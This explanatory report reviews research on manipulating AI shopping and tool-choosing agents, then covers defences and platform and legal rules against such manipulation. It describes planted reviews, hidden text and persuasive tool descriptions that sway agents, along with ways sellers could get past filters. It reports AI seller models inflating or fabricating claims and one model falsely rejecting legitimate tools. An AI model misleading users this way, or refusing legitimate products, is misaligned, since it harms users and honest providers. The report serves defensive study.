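The easiest defence to add is a sentence or two of advice in the agent's instructions, but it can make the agent easier to sway. Luo and Chen told the twelve models in FORGE to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims supported by several sources. The models then recommended fake brands more often, by 10.5 percentage points on average. For the six closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, the average increase was 24 points, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 44. The six open models recommended fake brands about 3 points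 less often.

The advice did the most harm in categories where the models had been fooled least often. Fooled rates rose by 32 points for smartphones but only 6 for restaurants, where most models already recommended the fake brand. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning makes a model consider a name it would otherwise have passed over, which may lead it to recommend the brand. The advice about agreement may also have backfired, since the fake brand appeared on three of the ten pages.

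Chen and colleagues had more success with a different prompt in SearchGEO. It drew on guidance from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, and told agents to examine their sources, cross-check claims and watch for injected instructions. They also ran the models inside the agent framework OpenClaw with nearly its default settings. These are the shares of manipulations that succeeded:

| Model | No defence | Defence prompt | Inside OpenClaw |
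|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt prevented about two thirds of successful manipulations with MiniMax-M2.7 but less than a quarter with Gemini 3 Flash. FORGE's advice made some models, including Gemini 3 Flash, at least 30 points worse. The two tests differ in language, wording and type of manipulation, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Developers can't assume that a cautious-sounding prompt is harmless.

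OpenClaw helped two of the models and slightly hurt the third. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of a single page that appeared to come from an authority rose from 27% to 59%. Chen and colleagues didn't isolate the part of OpenClaw that was responsible.

Narrower warnings have had little effect. Wang told five models that some of the listed tools were commercial partners, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly changed its picks, choosing the promoted tool 12 points less often. When Allouah and colleagues told shopping agents to ignore a product's position on the page, the effect of position on their choices did not shrink significantly.

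Having an agent review its own answer probably won't help much either. Chen and colleagues had each model answer consumer IT questions and rate the credibility of its answers from 0 to 1, then compared these ratings with blind ratings by GPT-5.4-mini. When the manipulation failed, the models' ratings were close to GPT-5.4-mini's, at 0.80 and 0.75. When it succeeded, the models rated their answers 0.61, while GPT-5.4-mini rated them 0.30.

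Checking the evidence behind each recommendation looks more promising. Wen and colleagues report that such checks reduced harmful promotion in SafeGEO by up to 39.2%. If that is a relative reduction, a rate of 80% would fall to about 49% in the best case.

Chen and colleagues also worry that people on cheaper plans will get less protection without knowing it. But smaller models aren't always easier to sway. GPT-5.4-mini was among the most resistant models in SearchGEO, and Gemini 3 Flash did much better than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in FORGE.

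### When caution blocks good products

An agent can avoid fake products by rejecting products so readily that it also turns away real ones. Dismissing a legitimate product as fabricated or unsafe is called a false rejection. In SearchGEO, Claude Sonnet 4.6 falsely rejected OpenClaw or its genuine skills in eight of ten requests.

The problem may be specific to OpenClaw. Chen and colleagues saw no false rejections from Claude in three similar tests with another agent framework, Hermes Agent, or in eight tests with ordinary developer tools. These samples are small, but they are some evidence that Claude doesn't distrust all software of this kind.

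A test that uses only manipulated pages can't measure false rejections, because an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues measured false rejections only for agent skills, so it is unclear how many good products their defence prompt would block. They also point out that false rejections can benefit manipulators, particularly in a category already full of invented brands.

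### Filtering sources and recommendations

Luo and Chen tested three defences that don't rely on the model's judgment of a page:

- The prior filter removes a brand from the answer unless the same model would have named it without reading any pages.
- The agreement filter removes a brand unless at least four of the ten retrieved pages mention it.
- Credibility re-ranking changes the order of the pages before the model reads them. News media and brands' own sites come first, then shops, then pages that anyone can write.

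| Defence | Fake recommendations removed | Legitimate recommendations lost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior filter | 95% | 62–79% | 6 open |
| Agreement filter | 90% | 52–73% | All 12 |
| Credibility re-ranking | 17% | None | 6 open |

The two filters catch nearly all the fakes, but they also throw away about two thirds of the good suggestions, and few people would use a shopping assistant that did that. Luo and Chen altered three pages, just below the agreement filter's threshold, so a seller who got a fake brand onto a fourth page could get past the filter.

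Re-ranking offers weak protection but does little harm. It reduced how often models were fooled from 50.4% to 42.1% on average, and all six models improved. A seller could counter it by building a website for the fake brand, because re-ranking moves brand-owned sites to the top along with news media.

Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-written sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran their 176 questions through the research agent Co-STORM. Blocking these sites keeps out anything planted on them. The average report cited about 13 sources instead of 15, because Co-STORM didn't search further to replace the missing pages. The average quality score of the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

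That is a very small loss, though the paper's summary describes the defence as degrading the reports. Zhang and colleagues argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes, so it may not reflect the value of firsthand experience. For example, someone who wants to know what canceling Xfinity is actually like might notice that firsthand accounts are missing. Blocking also doesn't protect against open sites that aren't on the list.

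A gentler option is to remove only suspicious text. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and it can catch computed strings that look like gibberish. Zhang and colleagues tested it and two related measures on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 without. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the three scored between 0.62 and 0.68. The planted text was more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so a filter that removed odd-sounding text would tend to remove real users' posts and keep the advertising.

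Sneh and colleagues found the same problem with promotional tool descriptions, which on average had lower perplexity than the originals. Combining perplexity with length separated the two groups much better, since the promotional descriptions were usually longer. But a filter like this could penalize honest providers who write long descriptions to document their tools fully.

A language model could read each page and judge whether someone had planted text in it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking only user-written pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, while checking every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. They didn't measure how accurate the check would be.

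Comparing the finished reports didn't expose the planted text either. A report with a planted recommendation resembled the clean report on the same question more than clean reports on related questions resembled one another. The recommendation of a fake restaurant takes up one sentence, which the agent writes in its own style.

Chen and colleagues think a real solution has to trace where claims come from and check whether agreeing sources are independent. Such a check would address the method that worked best in SearchGEO, but they didn't build one. Defending this way would also take more work than attacking, since a seller needs only a few easily made pages while the defender has to check the sources for every question.

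### What a marketplace can change

Wang argues that registries are the better place for defences, because one registry serves many different agents and most warnings work on only some of them. One option is to show each tool's limits in structured fields, such as "maximum recipients: 500", instead of in a paragraph. Wang tested this with pairs of tools in which one had a numeric limit too small for the task. GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool this often:

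| Format | No praise | Praise for the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Structured fields | 88% | 75% |

The gain from 49% to 88% combines two changes. When neither tool had praise, fields added only four percentage points, so nano could already compare most limits written in prose. The fields helped mainly by making praise less distracting.

Fields made no clear difference with the larger GPT-5.4-mini, which was tested on only two kinds of tool. It always picked the capable tool when descriptions contained no praise. When they did contain praise, it picked the capable tool 79% of the time with prose and 75% with fields. The evidence is therefore stronger for keeping sales text away from the agent than for using fields. A registry could still show that text to people after the agent has chosen. Providers would have no reason to pay for praise that agents never see.

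Fields don't prevent every mistake. Even without sales text, nano picked a tool with a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file in 30% of trials. Wang suggests stating limits in the units that tasks use, which would take a registry little effort. Providers can also enter false values in fields as easily as in prose, and Wang didn't test any way of verifying them.

"Sponsored" labels reduced the promoted tool's share more than the warning about commercial partners did. The share fell by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models Wang tested, and by a statistically insignificant 3 points in DeepSeek-V3. This may be because the label marks a specific tool, whereas the warning didn't identify which tools it meant. Most models still favored the promoted tool despite the label. A label for paid placement also wouldn't apply to a provider that praises its own tool without paying for placement.

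Randomizing the order of listings stops a provider from benefiting from always being listed first. This makes competition fairer, but it doesn't help an agent find a better tool. In the tool markets studied by Tang and colleagues, the order was random for every question, and buyers who defaulted to the first tool did about as badly as if they had chosen at random. If a store already lists its best products first, shuffling them would remove useful information.

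### Rewriting the sales pitch

A marketplace or an agent can also strip out salesmanship by paraphrasing. Sneh and colleagues had the model that chooses the tool first rewrite every description in an objective style. They tested this against a stock paragraph of praise and against ToolTweak, their automated method for rewriting names and descriptions. Then they let ToolTweak practice against the defence. With five similar tools, an even share would be 20%:

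| Model choosing the tool | Stock praise, before and after paraphrasing | ToolTweak, before and after | ToolTweak after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 89.4% → 22.7% | 50.7% → 32.7% | 44.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.4% → 37.5% | 73.6% → 63.3% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 68.6% → 30.2% | 81.6% → 48.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.2% → 32.7% | 45.9% → 34.3% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.1% → 21.3% | 48.6% → 30.1% | 37.5% |
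| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% → 20.4% | 33.9% → 27.2% | 34.4% |

Paraphrasing works well against stock praise. It is much less effective against ToolTweak, which hides its bias in claims that sound factual, because a faithful paraphrase would keep those claims. Paraphrasing also leaves the tool's name unchanged, and Sneh and colleagues found that names strongly influence the choice. With Qwen and Llama, a seller who practiced against the defence regained everything it had lost.

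Blankenstein and colleagues propose a method to stop an agent from favoring certain tools. A small model, Qwen3-14B, selects the tools that can do the task, and the software then picks one of those at random. Of the tools the small model selected, 99.6% were suitable, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones overall and 23% when only two tools were suitable. In the groups shown in their paper, GPT-4.1 mini's uneven choices became nearly even, except for one weather tool that it still rarely used.

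Choosing at random among the tools a small model judges suitable protects honest providers when the tools really are interchangeable, but it requires an extra model call. It does less for users, because the agent no longer looks for the best of the suitable tools. The small model also judges suitability from the provider's own text, so a bad tool that passes the filter on a false claim would be chosen as often as a good one.

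### Honest instructions for AI sellers

Some of the misleading text comes from AI sellers, which vendors can instruct to be honest. When Tang and colleagues added one sentence telling sellers to claim only what their tools return, even Gemini 3.8 Flash inflated its claims only mildly. The sentence is easy to add, but a vendor with a weak tool earns more by leaving it out. And in Yang and colleagues' market, merchants fabricated claims even when they were instructed to be honest.

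Tang and colleagues therefore want AI companies to test models as sellers before anyone deploys them in that role. The test would give a model accurate information about a product and a reason to exaggerate, with instructions that don't mention honesty. The score would be the number of claims the model makes that contradict the information it was given.

A marketplace could also count unsupported claims to spot a collapse early. In all four markets that collapsed, unsupported claims rose within three rewrites above the highest level seen in the other 16. This happened before buyers' success began to fall, or in the same round.

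Passing the test wouldn't make a model fully honest. The four most restrained models added few unsupported claims, but none removed the claims in the vendors' original descriptions that the sample record contradicted. A vendor could also choose a model that had failed, or train one to sell more aggressively.

### Records that sellers can't write

With most of these defences, the agent still has to judge text written to persuade it. A verified performance record is different because the seller can't write it. A marketplace can create these records by running each tool itself or logging what happens when customers use it. Tang and colleagues suggest showing the records next to each tool's description.

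Verification also lets buyers learn from what a seller leaves out. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analyzed sellers who can prove how good their products are but can't fake the proof. Their buyers can treat a missing proof as bad news, so nearly every seller has a reason to provide it.

Suppose four tools answer 92%, 83%, 25% and 0% of a buyer's questions. (The two best Amazon tools in Toolflation had the first two rates.) Each vendor can publish its test result or keep it private, but can't change it. A vendor publishes if its success rate *q<sub>j</sub>* is higher than the rate buyers expect from a silent tool:

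$$q_j > \mathbb{E}[q \mid \text{silent}]$$

1. If nobody publishes, a buyer expects the average, which is 50%. The vendors of the two best tools lose by looking average, so they publish.
2. The buyer now knows that a silent tool is one of the other two, whose average is 12.5%. The vendor of the 25% tool therefore does better by publishing too.
3. Only the tool that never works is still silent, and its silence gives it away.

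This process can't start if descriptions are unverified, because the vendor of the useless tool can also claim 92%. Roughly this happened in Toolflation, where the database of sellers' contact details was described as a product scraper.

The argument depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion when information is missing. None of these experiments tested whether AI agents do. A marketplace could help agents do this by marking tools that have no record or listing them last.

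### What verification can't do

Testing takes a lot of work. Tang and colleagues needed 300 runs to test the ten tools on each platform, and wrote the input for every run by hand. A marketplace with thousands of tools would need far more runs, and would have to repeat the tests when tools changed.

If vendors have to pay to publish, some will stay silent for reasons that have little to do with quality. Suppose publishing costs a vendor as much as it would gain from looking 15 percentage points better. The vendor of the tool that works 25% of the time would gain only 12.5 points by publishing, so it stays silent, and buyers can't tell its tool from the one that never works. A small company with a good tool may also stay silent, because it has fewer sales to cover the cost. Logs of real use are cheaper, but a new tool doesn't have any.

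Vendors can also game the test by learning which thirty products are in it and making sure their tools work for those. A marketplace can keep the questions secret and change them often, or rely on logs of real use, though a vendor could fill those logs with easy requests of its own. The grading can miss errors too. Tang and colleagues checked whether a tool returned a valid value for the field, so a plausible but wrong price would apparently have counted as a success.

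A single score can mislead buyers even when nobody cheats. The contact database in Toolflation scored zero, but it might have been the best tool on the list for someone who needed contact details. A useful record therefore has to show results for each kind of task.

Many qualities can't be tested well. A laboratory can measure a lamp's brightness, but not whether a particular person will like reading by it. A test also can't show whether an expense company will still protect its customers' data in two years. In FORGE, models were easiest to fool about restaurants, where quality is largely a matter of taste. An agent choosing a restaurant will probably have to keep relying on other people's opinions, and sellers can plant fake ones.

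## Rules against manipulating AI choices, and their enforcement

When an agent can't check a claim, a rule against inventing claims may still protect the user. Google, the main tool directories and some online communities now have such rules, but their harshest penalty is usually removing a seller's content. Consumer law can bring fines, though legislators wrote it assuming that people would read the sales pitch themselves.

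### Google's new definition of spam

On May 15, 2026, Google changed the definition of spam in its search policies. Schwartz gives both versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old one covered "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into ranking content highly". The new one covers techniques for getting content featured prominently, and one of its two examples is "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

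PPC Land (2026) points out that this adds no new prohibitions. It makes the existing ones, such as the ban on hidden text, apply explicitly to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search.

Google can rank an offending site lower or drop it from the results, either automatically or after a human review. It can also remove a site that keeps evading the policies from features such as Top Stories. There is no fine, and the penalty applies only in Google Search, so a page that Google removes may still reach ChatGPT. The new wording doesn't seem to cover Google's separate Gemini app, which repeated the hot-dog ranking.

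Some of the techniques sellers use fall clearly under existing bans, including hidden commands, keyword stuffing and large numbers of AI-written pages that add nothing. Others are harder to place:

- No category mentions companies that rank themselves first.
- Google bans buying links to improve a page's ranking, but a phrase such as "highest-rated for sciatica" can influence an AI answer without a link. PPC Land lists "inauthentic mentions" among the banned practices, but Google's policy has no such category. The phrase may come from a guide to AI search that Google published at the same time.
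- According to PPC Land, Google and Bing indicated informally in February 2026 that separate pages for AI crawlers count as cloaking, which Google bans. But the rule probably doesn't reach *Time*'s ads, because only other companies' bots see them.

Google doesn't define "manipulate" in the new sentence. A publisher who moves the answer to the top of an article so that an AI will cite it is also trying to influence the response. Google presumably doesn't object to that, but the sentence leaves unclear whether the test is truth, fit, openness or something else.

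### Spam updates with no named target

Google enforces these policies partly through spam updates, which improve its automated detection. The first update after the change ran from June 24 to June 26. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026) describes it as seemingly more widespread than most, but Google called it "a normal spam update". A second ran from August 18 to August 21, and Google's official notice, *August 2026 spam update* (2026), doesn't specify a target either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either update penalized anyone for manipulating AI answers.

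Google has often been slow to enforce new rules. It first penalized link spam manually, then released an update called Penguin in 2012, and did not fully deploy its current detection system until December 2022. PPC Land expects enforcement against paid brand mentions to develop similarly, because the signs of a fake mention are less well established than those of a fake link.

The updates can also hit sites that haven't spammed, and Search Engine Land's *Google June 2026 spam update done rolling out* (2026) says there will always be such cases. If an update has no stated target, a publisher who loses traffic may struggle to work out what, if anything, to fix.

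### What the tool directories forbid

The directories have more specific rules. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to plugins, which are packages of MCP tools, skills or both. They forbid any "model-readable fields" that manipulate how the model chooses between plugins, for example by telling it to prefer one. They also forbid:

- tool names such as `best` and `pick_me`;
- claims that nobody can verify;
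- comparisons with other products;
- advice to call a tool more broadly than its purpose justifies.

These rules would exclude many of the edits that worked in experiments, including superlatives and instructions to call a tool whenever possible. Tool descriptions must also state relevant limitations, which would include a 5 MB limit on files. These requirements are somewhat at odds with OpenAI's advice elsewhere to treat metadata like product copy.

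Anthropic has a similar policy for its directory, while the MCP Registry leaves most moderation to others:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | MCP Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales language | Forbids comparisons and unverifiable claims | Rejects tool descriptions that promote products | Removes it only if it amounts to spam |
| Steering the model away from other tools | Forbids it | Forbids it | Has no specific rule |
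| Checks before listing | Automated checks, then human review | Automated scan | Proof of ownership, limits on length |
| Checks after listing | Daily automated scan | Ongoing reviews, with tests of each tool for some listings | Removal by hand |

Enforcing a ban on sales language is fairly easy because a reviewer only has to read the text, but checking whether a description is accurate requires running the tool. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a developer submits five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it shouldn't act. The developer writes all eight, so a false claim could pass review if none of them tests it.

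Once a plugin is public, changes to its hosted tools go live after passing automated checks. If a check flags a new description, OpenAI keeps the old one in use, and the developer can appeal. These checks should catch a provider who adds crude praise after approval, but they may miss ToolTweak's factual-sounding claims.

At Anthropic, a server that passes the automated scan is normally listed as a "Community" connector. Reviewers test every tool in a connector only when Anthropic considers it for the "Verified" label, which happens if it seems highly useful to Claude's users. A little-known expense tool could therefore stay listed without anyone at Anthropic checking its description against what it does.

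The MCP Registry tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Its examples of spam include a server whose description is full of marketing copy and whose code does something unrelated. Marketing copy on a tool that works seems to be allowed. A removed entry stays in the registry's data with the status "deleted", so marketplaces that copy the data have to drop it themselves.

### Fake reviews under US law

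The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on consumer reviews took full effect in October 2024. A business may not write, create or sell a review by someone who doesn't exist or never used the product. It also may not buy such a review if it knew or should have known that the review was fake. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), which reproduces the rule, lists a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation.

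The rule also covers some rankings, because it bars a company from passing off a review site it controls as independent. A lamp maker probably complies if it openly ranks its own lamp first on its own website, but it would break the rule by publishing the same ranking on a site it runs under a name like "Independent Lamp Reviews". It is less clear whether the rule covers agencies that place praise for one client on other clients' websites, because the seller doesn't control those sites.

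The FTC sent ten warning letters in December 2025. In May 2026, the Justice Department filed a complaint against Premium Home Service, after a settlement with TruHeight, which sells supplements that are supposed to make children taller (Inside Privacy, *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*). The government is enforcing the Consumer Reviews Rule, but neither company is a GEO agency.

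### Claims that only a machine reads

The rule's definition of a consumer review covers a purported customer's evaluation on any site that is at least partly for such evaluations. It doesn't require a human reader, so a fake review on a shop's product page should count even if its author wrote it only for ChatGPT.

A forum post or a passage on the seller's own page is more likely to count as a testimonial, which the rule defines as a promotional message that consumers are "likely to believe" reflects a customer's experience. This definition covers a fake Reddit user's praise for a supplement. It may not cover praise from invented customers in hidden text, because consumers see that praise only if an agent repeats it.

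General US consumer law has the same difficulty. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. If an agent repeats a seller's claim that a 400-lumen lamp gives 800 lumens, the seller has misled the user through the agent. But if an agent silently picks an expense tool because of a false description, the user never hears a false statement. The law's ban on unfair practices might fit better, since it requires substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, but not deception.

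Empty praise is a bigger gap in the rules. US regulators generally leave phrases such as "world-class" alone because they assume reasonable people don't take them seriously. EU law similarly allows exaggerated statements that are not meant to be taken literally. But such praise clearly swayed the agents in Wang's study, and for now only the directories' rules deal with it.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists some practices, making them illegal whatever their effect on the average consumer. One is submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews, so the ban should apply even if the reviews were meant for a machine to read. Another is providing search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher rank. It is less certain whether this covers an agent's answer, because the agent often writes the search query itself.

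The directive also requires online marketplaces to tell shoppers the main factors behind their rankings. This disclosure doesn't show shoppers how a seller's text influenced an AI agent that read the list.

China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law bans false commercial publicity. It also bans helping another business with such publicity by organizing fake transactions or reviews. The second ban seems to cover GEO services like the one that invented customers for the Apollo-9, even when the service's vendor has no product of its own to sell.

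### Who answers for a fake review

Suppose a lamp maker pays a GEO agency to post fake reviews on a shop's website. ChatGPT repeats them, and a user buys a bad lamp.

Under the FTC's rule, the agency that created and sold the fake reviews is liable, and the lamp maker is liable for buying them if it should have known they were fake. The shop isn't liable for that purchase if it only hosts what customers submit. The rule doesn't seem to cover OpenAI either, because the provisions on spreading testimonials apply to a business that promotes itself or its own products. A store could be more exposed to liability if its own shopping assistant repeated a fake testimonial.

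The company that made the agency's software may also escape liability. On the day it announced the warning letters, the FTC issued an order finding that Rytr, an AI company that sold a writing assistant capable of generating reviews, was not responsible for fake reviews, despite an earlier settlement (DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025)).

Other laws may pose a greater risk to developers of agents. *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says* (Belanger, 2026) reports a German court's preliminary ruling that Google is liable for false statements in AI Overviews, which had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. The harmed companies were the ones described falsely, so a shopper who bought a bad product might not get the same protection. But the ruling suggests that developers can't always avoid liability by blaming their sources.

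The FTC has also proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer answers toward undisclosed goals. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, such steering may be illegal if it conflicts with the accuracy and objectivity that users expect. That might cover an assistant with secret instructions to favor sponsored flights, but it wouldn't obviously cover one that a seller had manipulated.

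### Reddit and its volunteers

Forums have to deal with planted posts whether or not the law reaches the sellers. The moderators of r/biohackers have tightened their rules, and others have too. Zhang and colleagues say that after they released an early version of their paper, several online communities reported such manipulation and changed their moderation.

Reddit is using AI to find stealth marketing, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). OpenAI and Google have deals to use Reddit's content, so the company has a commercial reason to keep that content trustworthy. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's AI tools cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Those figures cover spam and fake votes in general, so they don't show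 how many posts written for chatbots get through.

Volunteers still do much of the work, and 404 Media questions whether they can keep it up. They can also miss a lot, and Zhang and colleagues mention an editor on Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history over more than a decade before anyone noticed.

### Specific bans and vague ones

The best argument for rules is that they can work when a filter can't. A fluent fake review may look exactly like a real one, but an agency that sells a thousand of them has invoices, and its customers and employees can testify. Penalties can also raise the expected cost of fake reviews. The posts that Liu and colleagues bought cost about $1 each. If posts like those were fake reviews under US law, and the FTC won the maximum penalty for one in 10,000, the expected penalty would be about $5 per post. Courts can impose much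 less, however, and a Chinese vendor may have little to fear from the FTC.

Critics can reasonably argue that vague bans burden honest publishers. Google's rule covers attempts at manipulation, so a site can break it without changing any AI answers. Google also writes the rule, judges violations and runs the AI that produces the answers. Small publishers can't easily find out which edits are safe and may stop trying to be cited, while large companies can hire specialists to interpret the policy.

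Even specific rules can favor established companies. OpenAI bans comparisons, so a new expense tool can't say that it handles more currencies than the market leader, even if that's true. Its plugin description can't advertise a lower price either. The tool can still list the currencies it supports, but the agent has to detect the difference. Anthropic ranks its directory by usage, which also helps tools that already have users.

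Still, the bans on fake reviews and on telling a model to prefer one tool are clear enough for an honest seller to follow without a lawyer. The objection to vagueness applies mostly to Google's new sentence, and Google has already shown how to make a rule like that clearer.

Google's site reputation policy covers outside content that a website publishes mainly to exploit the site's good ranking. In Google's examples, a publisher can run a coupon section with a partner if it takes editorial responsibility, but an unsigned article about CBD oil, copied from a marketplace onto a business site, will probably bring a penalty. The European Commission opened an investigation into this policy in November 2025. Google now says that in Europe it may rank such pages separately from the rest of the site instead of penalizing them, and site owners there can take disputes to mediation. With similar examples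 for AI answers, a lamp maker could learn whether it may rank its own lamp first and what it has to disclose if it does.
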